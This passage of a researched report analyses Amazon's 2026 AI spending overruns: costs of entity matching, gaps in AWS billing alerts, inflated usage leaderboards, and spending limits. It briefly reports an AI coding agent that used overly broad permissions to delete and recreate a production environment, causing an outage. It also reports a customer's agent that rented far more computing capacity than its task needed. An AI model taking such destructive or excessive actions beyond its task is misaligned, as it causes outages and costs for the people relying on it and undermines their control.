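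Book records from two sources are the one large exception to the averages. GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.0% on these and the smallest matcher only 58.7%. In 82% of the matching pairs in the test, the two records had combinations of fields that never appeared in training. When Zhang and colleagues reduced that share to 17%, the trained matchers found 96% to 97% of the true matches. A general model is therefore a better choice when records arrive in many unpredictable formats, as they may well do in a marketplace with many sellers.

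Guo and colleagues found a similar weakness in Ditto, an older trained matcher. It scored 85.6% when they trained it separately on each of seven datasets, and 59.8% when they trained it once on a different dataset.

Earlier papers, written when models were more expensive, found the same difference in cost. In *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2023), later updated with prices from August 2024, GPT-4 cost 0.474 cents per pair of products and had an F1 of 89.6%. GPT-4o mini, after training on the task, cost 0.003 cents and scored 88.9%. The token counts in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching* (2024) imply that training it on a small set of product pairs cost about $5.50. In *AnyMatch* (2024), GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than a small matcher but cost 3,899 times as much to run.

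### The cost of matching 50 million listings

Suppose a shop has 50 million listings to match, and each model call costs $0.009. Sending every listing to the model once costs $450,000. If ordinary code handles 95% of them, only the remaining 2.5 million go to the model, which costs $22,500.

Blocking often leaves several candidates for each listing. If there are ten and the program makes a separate call for each, the listing costs ten times as much as it would with one candidate. The program could instead put all ten in one call and ask the model to choose one or none. If each candidate is 150 tokens long, the nine extra candidates add about 0.4 cents to the call at Sonnet's early 2026 price.

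| | All 50 million listings | Only the hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One call with one candidate | $450,000 | $22,500 |
| One call with ten candidates | $652,500 | about $32,600 |
| Ten calls with one candidate each | $4.5 million | $225,000 |

A team that budgeted for one model call per listing and then built a system that made ten would go 900% over budget, close to the 860% reported at Amazon. Nothing known outside the company connects the two figures. But the mistake would be easy to make, since both designs need one answer per listing and differ by a single loop in the program.

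Judging each candidate in a separate call can also be less accurate than choosing from a list in one call. Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,800 records with ten candidates each, where at most one candidate was right. Separate calls cost $2.19 and scored 46.7%, while choosing from the list cost $0.15 and scored 69.9%. A model that judges each candidate alone can't compare it with the others. However, when a model chooses from a list, its answer depends partly on where the right candidate appears.

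Their own system scored 76.1% for $0.13, not counting a one-off training cost. It first chooses from the four most likely candidates, then checks the answer with a smaller model, and makes more calls on a record only if the results conflict. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) instead has the model sort a set of records into groups, which also replaces many pairwise comparisons with one call.

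The figure of $0.009 per call is fairly high for this work. Zhang and colleagues' records average between 27 and 163 tokens each, so two records and a short instruction might come to 350 tokens. With a one-word answer, that call would cost about a tenth of a cent on Sonnet, and 50 million calls would cost about $53,000. Asking the model to explain each decision would increase the cost.

Whether ordinary code can settle 95% of the listings depends on the data. When Tuccari and colleagues searched Scopus for 39,812 academics by name, city and year, only 0.56% of the searches returned more than one candidate. But 41% returned none, and a single candidate can still be the wrong person, so fewer searches were easy to settle than the low rate of multiple candidates suggests.

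### What a pilot can and cannot show

A team can measure most of this in a pilot before it commits to a full run. People work out the right answers for a random sample of listings, and the team runs the complete system on the same sample. Comparing the two sets of answers gives precision and recall. Dividing the bill by the number of listings gives an average cost, which the team can multiply by the size of the catalogue to estimate the cost of a full run. If the system made ten calls per listing instead of one, a trial on a thousand listings would cost $90 instead of $9, so even a small pilot would reveal the extra calls.

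A mixed design needs a larger sample, because the total cost depends on how many listings are hard. If 50 of 1,000 sampled listings need the model, the true share is probably between 3.8% and 6.5%, and the full run would cost between about $17,000 and $29,000. Accuracy estimates are uncertain in the same way. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a manual check of 100 random author names, of which 96% were correct. That result is consistent with a true rate of about 90% to 98%, which on 50 million listings would mean between 0.8 million and 5 million errors.

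How a team draws the sample matters as much as its size. If people label only the pairs that survive blocking, the pilot can't detect the matches that blocking lost. Sampling the author file too is even more misleading. If 20 authors in the full file share a name, a 1% sample will usually contain at most one of them. The matching would then look more accurate than it is because the pilot has too few namesakes, and cheaper because each listing has too few candidates. Sampling the listings but searching the whole author file is much safer.

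Even a well-drawn sample can mislead if the data changes afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found an example in a dataset of films. In the training data, only 0.5% of the non-matching pairs had identical titles, so a shared title nearly always meant a match. In the test data the figure was 28.7%. The smallest matcher had a precision of 96.9% on the test data, but the precision of the largest version fell to 76.4% because it had come to rely on titles. Its validation data would not have revealed the problem, because shared titles were as rare among non-matching pairs there as in the training data. A shop could face the same problem if it tested a matcher on books from established publishers and then added many self-published books with common titles.

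A project can also fail when its matching is as accurate as expected from the pilot. An accuracy of 98.4%, the figure for GPT-4o on the sanctions data, would still leave 800,000 of 50 million listings with a wrong answer. If the shop cannot afford to find and correct those, it may not use the results at all. The fuller accounts do not report whether Amazon ran a pilot.

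## Why an AI overspend can go unnoticed for months

A faulty job costs more every day it runs, so the waste depends on how soon somebody notices. On Amazon's matching project, it took five months for somebody to notice, and the published accounts do not explain why. No source shows whether the project used the same billing system as Bedrock's customers, or whether the team used any of AWS's cost-monitoring tools. However, AWS documents those tools in detail, and a charge at any large company goes through much the same steps before it reaches someone who can stop it.

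### From the model call to a person who can stop it

The provider first counts the tokens in each call, and this count is fairly reliable because the provider's income depends on it. AWS also logs the calls in CloudTrail, its record of activity in a customer's account, within minutes, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). But the log doesn't include prices, so a programmer who looked at it might see only a busy program.

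The provider then turns the counts into charges. On AWS, these can take up to 24 hours to appear in Cost Explorer, the tool customers use to look up their spending. Somebody then has to match each charge to a project. If several teams share an account and nothing distinguishes their calls, the company knows what it spent on Claude but not which team spent it.

Once a charge has an owner, someone has to compare it with a budget. Software can't do this if the budget exists only in a planning document. If software can, its alert has to reach someone who still works on the project and reads the messages. Unless the company has set a hard spending limit, that person then has to recognise the spending as a mistake and have the authority to stop the job. An engineer who sees a high bill for a new system may assume a manager approved it, while a finance manager may assume the engineers expected it.

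Small customers skip most of these steps. InfoQ describes two AWS customers who learned of unexpected bills from their credit card charges. One was a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in a day by calling Claude through Bedrock. The other had given an AI agent full access to an AWS account. The agent rented far more computing capacity than its task needed, and the owner noticed a day later, when a $6,531 charge appeared on the card.

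Someone paying by card would notice a bill a thousand times the usual size. The engineers on Amazon's matching project were not paying for it themselves, and its cost could easily have gone unnoticed in a much larger total.

### How quickly the budget would have run out

Suppose the project spent $1.8 million evenly over five months, or $12,000 a day for 150 days. It would have used up its estimated budget of $187,500 on day 16 and kept spending for another 134 days. The date is the same whether the $1.8 million was the total or only the overrun, because total spending is 9.6 times the budget in both cases.

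Delays in the billing data explain very little of this. Charges can take 24 hours to appear, and AWS typically updates AWS Budgets, the tool that compares spending with a budget, every 8 to 12 hours. If both delays were at their longest, an alert would arrive 36 hours after the budget ran out, and the project would have spent another $18,000 by then.

The Next Web blames the monthly billing cycle, since an invoice arrives long after the calls it covers. That could explain a delay of several weeks, but five months include at least four month-ends. If spending was even, each full month cost about $360,000, nearly twice the budget for the whole project. If the team received monthly bills, somebody must have missed or misread several of them.

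The timing changes considerably if the spending was uneven. The table compares four ways of spending $1.8 million within 150 days. The last column shows what the overrun would have been if someone had stopped the job 36 hours after the budget ran out.

| Spending pattern | Budget runs out | Overrun 36 hours later |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount every day | Day 16 | $18,000 |
| Rising steadily from zero | Day 49 | about $12,000 |
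| On budget for 100 days, then a fault | Day 102 | about $50,000 |
| Everything in the first week | Day 1 | about $386,000 |

The third pattern assumes that the team planned to spend $1,250 a day, so the budget would have lasted 150 days. In the first three patterns, acting on an alert would have prevented nearly all of the $1.61 million overrun. If the team had spent all the money in the first week, the delay alone would have cost twice the budget, but acting on the alert would still have saved more than $1.2 million. In that case, finding out on day 10 instead of day 150 would not have reduced the bill.

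It is also unclear whether the five months are counted from the start of the project or the start of the fault, though the wording in Tom's Hardware suggests the fault. If so, the team may already have spent part of the budget as planned when the fault began. If it had spent $100,000 by then, the remaining $87,500 would have lasted only about eight days at an even rate. If the five months are counted from the start of the project, the fault could have begun much later, and people would have had far less than five months to notice it.

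Amazon caught the logistics overrun in just over two weeks. Both projects were Amazon's, so the difference in detection time is more likely to come from what each team checked than from slow billing data.

### What a budget alert can miss

AWS Budgets lets customers set a budget for a given period and sends them a message when spending passes a threshold they chose, or is forecast to. It covers Claude on Bedrock, so a team using Bedrock as an ordinary customer could have had a warning if somebody had set up a budget.

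The budget period matters more than the delay. A single budget of $187,500 for the whole project would trigger an alert on day 16 of even spending. AWS sends an alert about actual spending only once per budget period, so the team would get no more alerts in the remaining 134 days. A monthly budget of $37,500, the same total spread over five months, would trigger an alert on day 4 and another in each of the next four months. AWS recommends budgets that renew automatically, because a budget with fixed dates expires and its alerts stop. A project that ran late could therefore lose its alerts just as it was going over budget.

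Forecast alerts may be slower rather than faster on a new project, because AWS needs about five weeks of usage data before it can make a forecast. At $12,000 a day, the matching project would have spent $420,000 by then, more than twice its budget.

A budget for a whole account can also hide one project's overspending. Suppose several teams share an account with a monthly budget of $3 million and normally spend $2.5 million in total. A runaway job that adds $360,000 brings the total to $2.86 million, so an alert set at 100% of the budget would not go out.

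Even if an alert goes out, the engineers may not be able to see the budget behind it. AWS shows a budget only to people with access to the account that created it, and a finance department may create it in the company's central account. Reorganisations can also hide earlier spending. When an account leaves a company's group of accounts, its budgets count only the costs from then on, so a project that had already spent 90% of its budget would appear to have spent nothing. AWS does not notify anyone of the change.

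### Cost Anomaly Detection and the gap for Claude

Budget alerts depend on someone choosing a sensible threshold. AWS Cost Anomaly Detection instead estimates expected spending from a customer's past spending, allowing for weekly and monthly patterns and gradual growth. It runs about three times a day, but because it relies on data from Cost Explorer, it can take up to 24 hours to detect a problem. It then lists up to ten likely causes, broken down by service, account, region and type of use.

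Under the default settings, AWS sends an alert only if the unexpected spending is at least $100 and more than 40% of the expected amount. A fault costing $12,000 a day would trigger an alert in an account that normally spent $10,000 a day on the same service. In an account that normally spent $40,000, the same fault would be a 30% rise, so AWS would not send an email, though the anomaly would still appear in the billing console.

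The software may never flag a job that is too expensive from its first day, because it looks for changes in spending. It needs ten days of history before it can detect unusual spending on a new service. If the matching project had been the only user of Claude in its account and had spent $12,000 on each of those days, the software might have treated $12,000 as normal. It might also have treated a slow rise as ordinary growth.

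Whether a customer notices an overspend depends largely on which costs it monitors together. If spending on one service rises while spending on another falls by the same amount, a monitor on the account's total detects nothing, but a monitor on each service would detect the rise. A team that moved work from ordinary servers to a language model, as the engineers described, could at least partly produce this pattern.

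Until August 2026, Cost Anomaly Detection did not cover Claude on Bedrock because it excluded purchases made through AWS Marketplace, AWS's shop for other companies' products. Bedrock customers bought Anthropic's models through Marketplace, and the charges appeared on the bill under "Anthropic, PBC". AWS explained the exclusion in a note in its user guide and told customers to use AWS Budgets for those charges. A customer who had not read the note could easily have taken the lack of alerts as a sign that spending on Claude was normal.

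At the time of the overspending, AWS's main product for detecting unusual spending did not cover Claude on Bedrock. The Next Web argued that Amazon already sold the controls that would have caught the problem, but the ones it listed (batch pricing, caching, prompt routing and cheaper models) can only lower a bill, not alert anyone that it is too high.

On 19 August, three weeks after the engineers' meeting, AWS (2026) extended Cost Anomaly Detection to Claude and other companies' models on Bedrock. Customers who use AWS's standard monitor do not have to set anything up. The announcement does not mention Amazon's own overspending, and no source connects the extension to it.

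This gap would help explain the five months if the matching project ran on Bedrock under ordinary customer billing and the team relied on Cost Anomaly Detection. Published reports don't establish either condition, and Amazon may well charge its own teams through a different system. AWS also excludes "internal" accounts when it sets up Cost Anomaly Detection automatically for new customers. It does not define the term there, but if it means Amazon's own accounts, a team at Amazon would have had to turn the tool on manually. Even for an ordinary customer, the gap could not fully explain the five months, because AWS Budgets already covered Claude.

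### Finding out who spent the money

Until April 2026, teams that shared an AWS account saw their Bedrock costs as a single line on the bill. AWS's *Track Amazon Bedrock Costs by Caller Identity with IAM Principal-Based Cost Allocation* explains that to find out which team was responsible, someone had to match CloudTrail's log of calls with the billing data by hand, which was slow and prone to error. The senior employee who complained to the Financial Times about how hard it was to work out the cost of anything related to AI may have had this kind of problem in mind.

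On 9 April, AWS began to let customers break down Bedrock costs by the user or role that made the calls. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a particular job. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026) explains that a company can label its users and roles by team or project and then look up what each one spends. On 11 August, AWS extended this breakdown to a second route for sending calls to Bedrock (*Amazon Bedrock expands IAM principal cost allocation to the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, 2026).

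If the five months began around the end of February, an ordinary AWS customer would not have had this feature for roughly the first 40 days. A project spending at an even rate would have spent about $480,000 in that time.

The labels can take 24 hours to appear in the billing system and another 24 to become active, according to AWS's *Using IAM principal for cost allocation*. Only the company's central billing account can activate them. AWS's *IAM principal attribution* says they apply only to later costs, so a team that added labels after a suspicious bill could not use them to explain that bill.

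Many companies send their model calls through a gateway, a shared program that passes requests on to the model. AWS then records the gateway's role as the caller, so every team's spending appears under one name unless the company gives each team its own role or has the gateway label calls by team or user.

Even with correct labels, the most detailed billing data is a daily total for each type of use, so it doesn't show what any single call cost. At $0.009 a call, $12,000 pays for about 1.3 million calls. The charge is the same whether those calls match 1.3 million new listings, in which case the job may be working well, or process the same listings as the night before, which wastes the money.

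AWS also offers detailed logs of individual calls, but someone still has to check whether the answers were useful. One way is to divide each day's cost by the number of new listings the system matched correctly. A $12,000 job costs one cent per match if it produces 1.2 million new matches, but a dollar per match if it produces only 12,000. This calculation requires the matching system's own records and regular accuracy checks, which an AWS bill doesn't include.

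### Alerts that nobody acts on

An AWS alert failed in July 2026, in a case that did not involve AI spending. At 7:38 pm Pacific time on 16 July, AWS began showing customers hugely inflated estimates of their bills. The Stack (2026) reported that AWS's alarms detected the problem eight minutes later but neither stopped the estimates nor alerted the engineers. The engineers learned of it from customers at 12:19 am, more than four and a half hours later.

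The same fault triggered false warnings about budgets and unusual spending. Some estimates exceeded a quadrillion dollars and were obviously wrong, but others showed large increases that a customer might have believed. False warnings can make people slower to act on real ones. This incident happened too late to explain much of the five months that the matching project's overspend went unnoticed.

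Alerts can also go to the wrong person. When AWS sets up Cost Anomaly Detection automatically, it sends a daily email to the account owner's registered address. In a large company, this could be a shared mailbox that the project's engineers never open. The email lists only the ten most expensive anomalies, and an extra $12,000 a day might not be among them.

Someone who does read the alert still has to find the cause. On 8 June, AWS (2026) added a tool that uses its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to work out whether costs rose because of more use or a higher price. If the cause was more use, the tool traces the increase to particular calls and users. AWS expects this to take minutes instead of hours. But the tool starts from an anomaly the software has already detected, so it could not have investigated Claude's costs on Bedrock before the August extension.

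InfoQ recommends alerts based on the log of calls, which is available about a day before the charges. A day's warning could have saved the agency whose keys attackers stole almost all of the $14,000. The matching project, at a steady $12,000 a day, would have saved only $12,000 from a warning a day sooner, so it needed fast alerts much less. A person who checked the project's costs once a week and could stop the job would have kept the overrun below $100,000, even with billing data a day old.

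## How Amazon pushed staff to use AI and then pulled back

By late February 2026, when the matching project's overspending had apparently begun, Amazon was well into a campaign pressing its employees to use more AI. The company did not visibly change course until late May.

### Targets and dashboards

In June 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy emailed all staff, predicting that AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce and urging them to "use and experiment with AI whenever you can" (Bansal, *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, 2026). Amazon released its own AI coding tool, Kiro, the next month. In November, it told engineers that it did not plan to support additional coding tools from outside suppliers, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025).

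Amazon encouraged staff to use AI partly through voluntary activities, such as an internal competition in which it says more than 1,500 employees built apps with AI. But in February 2026, The Information reported that Amazon also tracked how often employees used AI, through a system called Clarity that also records office attendance. The following month, Bansal interviewed more than half a dozen current and former employees for the Guardian. They described a dashboard of each team's AI use, and one engineer said a senior colleague checked it every day.

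Amazon's retail division had its own targets. It wanted 80% of its engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, and about 60% had done so by February, according to an internal document summarised in Drecksler's (2026) *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams*. The division also expected most teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold. Amazon's most senior leaders followed the results, according to People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*.

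The 80% figure in several reports does not always refer to the same thing. In the retail document, it is the share of teams that should change how they work. Bansal's interviewees said some managers wanted 80% of their team to use AI each week. The Financial Times later reported a similar weekly target of more than 80% for Amazon's developers in general.

Amazon told the Guardian that it did not require teams to use AI or instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations, but employees said that promotion documents now included a question about how the candidate had used AI. The Asia Business Daily's *How Much Are You Using Our AI?* reported that Amazon included AI use in personnel evaluations. Amazon's denial could be accurate if individual managers chose to look at usage figures. Amazon had laid off 30,000 people in the four months before Bansal's article, so employees had reason to treat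 a target as a requirement.

### Needless tasks for higher scores

On 12 May, the Financial Times reported that some Amazon employees were running AI agents on unnecessary tasks to increase their token use, a practice called tokenmaxxing. PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use* identifies the tool as MeshClaw, an internal product that let employees build agents to do tasks for them. One employee told the Financial Times that tracking use "creates perverse incentives".

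Those accounts came from people describing what their colleagues did, but in early June, 404 Media reported that some employees admitted inflating their own positions on KiroRank, a leaderboard that ranked staff by their AI use. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), one employee started cheating after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. The employee said workers could automate prompts that had nothing to do with their jobs, and described maximising the output as "the most fun I've had at work". The leaderboard also came with badges, known as PhoneTool awards.

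The admissions are good evidence that tokenmaxxing happened at Amazon, but nobody has published how many employees did it or how much it cost.

Amazon said in May that it had no central mandate to use AI. It described the leaderboards as dashboards, and said it tracked tokens to understand cost and efficiency and did not encourage using them to measure developers' performance. It had also told staff that the statistics would not count in performance reviews. It defended MeshClaw as a way to automate repetitive work.

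According to Retail Systems' *Amazon employees 'inflate AI usage' numbers with unnecessary tasks*, Amazon had by then restricted access to the statistics to employees and their managers. Before that, it had posted figures for whole teams. The restriction would have reduced competition between colleagues, but it didn't address the worry that managers were watching. It also seems not to have covered KiroRank, which Tech Newsday describes as widely accessible inside Amazon.

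### Why a ranking by tokens rewards waste

An employee who uses extra tokens to climb a leaderboard may gain a badge or a manager's approval. Amazon pays for the tokens, and the employee spends only a few minutes setting up an agent. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that people who expect to succeed by using more of a resource will of course use more of it. He also said, in support of having some incentive, that most people won't change how they work without one.

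A weekly target is much less wasteful than a ranking. An employee can meet the target with one short question that costs about a cent, and gains nothing from asking a second. A ranking sets no upper limit on use, and each person who inflates their score pushes honest colleagues down the list, giving them a reason to do the same.

Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, both use the fifty-step agent described earlier. When caching works, each session uses about 2.7 million tokens and costs about $1.40, including the output. In one month, Ana runs 20 sessions and finishes 20 changes to the company's software. Ben also runs 20 sessions but finishes only 10 changes of similar difficulty. He then runs another 100 sessions in which the agent sorts the same old emails.

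| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 20 | 120 |
| Tokens used | 54 million | 324 million |
| Cost to the company | $28 | $168 |
| Finished changes | 20 | 10 |
| Cost per finished change | $1.40 | $16.80 |

A ranking by tokens puts Ben first, with six times Ana's score, although Ana did twice as much work at a sixth of the cost.

Ben's needless sessions cost only $140 a month, so a manager would probably not notice them. If the matching project spent its $1.8 million evenly, its monthly spending equaled the waste of about 2,600 employees like Ben.

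Real differences between heavy and average users are smaller than in this example but follow the same pattern. TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets* cites a study by Jellyfish, a company that analyses engineering work, which found that the heaviest AI users consumed about ten times as many tokens as average but were only twice as productive. The extra tokens may not explain all of that difference in productivity, because engineers who were already productive may have used AI more.

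### Measuring finished work instead

If the company ranked Ana and Ben by finished changes, Ana would come first. But Ben could split each of his 10 changes into three and report 30. A team told to release software three times as fast could meet that target the same way, without producing anything more.

Counting changes also favours easy work. An engineer who spends a month finding one serious fault has a single change, while a colleague who corrects spelling mistakes may have dozens. The count includes changes that cause problems later, unless the company waits to see how they perform before counting them.

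Dividing the cost by the number of changes would expose Ben's email sorting. But it could also discourage an engineer from trying an agent on a hard problem, because a failed attempt would raise the cost without adding a change.

The retail division's document shows that Amazon knew about this kind of problem. It cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The division therefore tracked several measures, including how often each engineer released software and how satisfied employees were with the tools. Another measure, "Value Deriving Events", counted actions such as generating an output or giving feedback on one, and employees could inflate this count nearly as easily as a token count.

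None of these measures covers what a program costs to run. An engineer could use very few tokens to write a matching program, release it once and score well on every measure of coding, even if the program then made millions of model calls a day.

### The end of KiroRank

Amazon shut down KiroRank on 29 May. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees that it had begun with "good intentions" but had raised costs because people inflated their token use, according to HRD's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," Treadwell said.

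Amazon gave a different reason in its internal announcement. It said the leaderboard and awards were meant to make employees aware of what AI could do and had succeeded, since most of the company now used it. Several employees suspected that the real reasons were the cheating and the expense.

Amazon gave the press a different account, describing KiroRank as a beta dashboard that "was not a formal or approved tool". A group of employees had built it to draw attention to how AI could speed up their work, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Amazon also told Lichtenberg that only some employees had used it (*‘We may be flying blind’*, 2026).

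These explanations are compatible, but cost is the most convincing reason for closing the leaderboard. Treadwell gave this reason to Amazon's own staff, and it was less flattering to the company than saying that KiroRank had succeeded. Employees could also plausibly have built KiroRank without formal approval. It would still have been harmful, since at least one employee cheated on it in response to a manager's criticism.

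Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments". heise online describes it as how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code, while Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* describes it as AI-assisted code that actually ships. An engineer who regularly uses AI on code that never ships could count under the first description but not the second. Under either description, an engineer gets no credit for solving a problem well without AI.

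Treadwell also asked staff to focus on building better products rather than on how much they used AI. However, none of the accounts of the closure states that Amazon dropped its target for weekly AI use.

### Limits on AI use in July

In July, 404 Media reported that companies in many industries were restricting employees' AI use to control costs. Its evidence included leaked chats, emails and images of internal dashboards from about half a dozen companies, among them Amazon. Companies were asking workers to choose less powerful models, and some had cut off access to certain models. The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* had reported in June that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping use.

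404 Media's report is good evidence that Amazon had become concerned about the cost of its employees' AI use. It is weaker evidence of what Amazon did in response, because its list of measures describes the companies as a group. It does not establish that Amazon set a fixed limit for each employee or withdrew any particular model.

Amazon had also opened Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to staff during 2026, after complaints about its earlier restrictions, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*. Some engineers had found it awkward to promote Claude Code to AWS customers when they couldn't use it at work. An Amazon spokesperson said that teams still mainly used Kiro and that 83% of engineers used it.

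These reports suggest that Amazon still wanted its engineers to use AI but had become less tolerant of waste. The engineers' presentation about the three overruns fits that change.

### The outages and the rules that followed

Amazon had tightened some of its rules because of safety concerns before it closed KiroRank. In mid-December 2025, AWS's cost-tracking tool, Cost Explorer, was disrupted for 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

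Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It described the interruption as extremely limited. The interruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for permission before acting by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers rely on.

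The two accounts are largely compatible. The engineer's role had too many permissions, and an AI agent used them to do something drastic. Better access controls would have prevented the outage, as Amazon argues, but the agent's decision may still have been a bad one. An unnamed senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

The newspaper reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

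The outages in March 2026 were much more serious for customers. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a single week. During one, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* lists reported losses of 120,000 orders from an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million from another on 5 March.

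The Financial Times reported that an internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Treadwell, who oversees the website's infrastructure, acknowledged in a note to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

Amazon disputed the link to AI, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting one engineer's mistake have such a broad effect. That is hard to reconcile with its own account that the engineer's mistake was to follow an AI tool's advice. The wiki could also have misled someone who read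 it directly, but they might have noticed how old the page was.

Amazon then reportedly introduced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments. Engineers had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Both accounts could be accurate if the reset applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not they involved AI.

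These rules would probably have done little to prevent the overspending. Peer review and reliability checks help stop changes that break a website, but a matching program can pass both and still call a model too often. The reset also covered systems that shoppers use directly, which may not have included a background job that matches author records. Reviewers could have caught the problem if they had asked how many model calls the program would make, but the published descriptions of the rules don't mention cost.

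### Whether the push caused the July overruns

The pressure to adopt AI could explain why teams gave work to language models. When the matching project began overspending, the retail division wanted most of its teams to adopt AI practices and release software three times as fast, so a team might well have used a model rather than spend weeks writing matching rules, or skipped a proper pilot. That would fit the engineers' explanation of the overspending.

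But no published account shows that pressure from managers caused any of the three overruns. The team that matched authors with products may have sensibly chosen Claude Sonnet because its records were too inconsistent for ordinary code. The work sounds like the retail division's, but the fuller accounts don't identify the team, so the division's targets may not have applied to it.

Tokenmaxxing is a less likely cause. KiroRank scored employees' activity in Kiro, so a program that sent catalogue records to Sonnet would not normally have raised anyone's score. The matching project also had a budget and a business purpose, and an employee who only wanted to climb the leaderboard could have run an agent on old emails instead.

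While Amazon was giving badges for heavy AI use, an engineer might have taken a large token count as a sign that the project was going well. That could help explain why nobody questioned the spending, though there is no direct evidence. It can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon caught the logistics overrun much sooner during the same push to use AI.

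## Ways to limit spending on AI models

When the overruns became public in July 2026, Amazon's engineers were already working on automatic controls to prevent more of them. TechSpot, citing people familiar with the situation, reported that these would limit how AI systems are used and track spending better in real time. The Next Web describes them as caps on what a project can spend before the invoice arrives. A spending cap stops a job, while a limit on use might only mean that a team needs approval for an expensive model. Amazon has not published the design, so it is unclear which description is more accurate.

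Other companies' controls are better documented. Some act before a model call, some while an agent is running, and others only lower the price.

### Hard spending limits

A hard spending limit blocks further model calls once the budget runs out. Before each call, a program looks up how much the project has spent and refuses the call if there isn't enough money left. Unlike an alert, this doesn't depend on anyone reading a message.

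Before sending a call, a program can calculate the most it could cost by counting the input tokens and setting a maximum for the output. The exact cost depends on the length of the answer, which isn't known in advance. For the earlier call with 2,000 input tokens, a maximum of 1,024 output tokens would limit the cost to about 2.1 cents on Claude Sonnet. To enforce a strict limit, the program would set aside that amount and release the unused part, usually more than half, when the answer arrived.

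On 1 December 2026, AWS announced Amazon Bedrock Gateway at its re:Invent conference. Administrators can use it to choose which models each user or group can call and to set a budget in dollars for each user or group. For example, a company might set a higher limit for researchers than for accountants (Kelly, 2026, *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*). According to AWS's announcement, *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能* (2026), the gateway enforces these budgets before a request reaches the model.

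Accounts differ on whether the gateway blocks calls automatically at the limit. 何 (2026), in *AWS 推出全新 AI 控管功能 智慧模型路由助企業大砍半數成本*, writes that it does, while Kelly writes that administrators can issue a block. According to EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026), approaching a limit can trigger either an alert or a block. If so, a company could use the gateway and still get only a warning.

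The gateway also covers models that other providers or the company itself host, so a team can't avoid its limit by moving its calls elsewhere. It is still in gated preview, so customers need AWS's approval to try it. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) also describes the dollar limits as a preview. AWS has a commercial reason to offer these limits. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said unpredictable bills were holding back the adoption of autonomous agents.

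Before the gateway, AWS customers could build a limit themselves. HKU SPACE's *Build a proactive AI cost management system for Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of a 2025 AWS article, describes a program that compares current token use with a stored limit and allows or refuses each Bedrock request. HKU SPACE's *Tokenomics at scale*, another repost, describes a system at Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple devices. When an engineer's spending passes a threshold, Jamf's program changes that engineer's permissions and sends a message explaining why. The restriction applies from the engineer's next call, but the program must first detect the spending, so any delay in the spending data delays the restriction.

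### How spending can pass a hard limit

Even a hard limit can let some extra spending through. Suppose the system checks the budget only when an agent starts, and 500 agents have just started when the money runs out. If each completes the fifty-step run from the earlier example without prompt caching, at $8.10 per run, together they will exceed the budget by about $4,000.

If the system checks the budget before every model call, each agent can finish only the call it has already sent once the budget runs out. Even if all 500 agents were on their fiftieth and most expensive step, they would exceed the budget by about $155. Setting aside the highest possible cost of each call before sending it would prevent this overrun.

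A spending limit overshoots by more when it relies on older data. If the matching project had spent $12,000 a day, a limit based on day-old spending data would have allowed another $12,000 in charges. That is only about 6% of the project's estimated budget of $187,500, so even a limit with a one-day delay would have been far better than none.

### When a limit stops useful work

A limit can also stop work that is worth paying for. If matching a catalogue costs $200,000 and the limit is $187,500, the job stops with about 6% of the listings unmatched. This does little harm if the program saves its results as it goes, because someone can raise the limit and resume the job. But if a limit stops the fifty-step agent after 40 steps, the company has spent $5.28 and may have no usable result.

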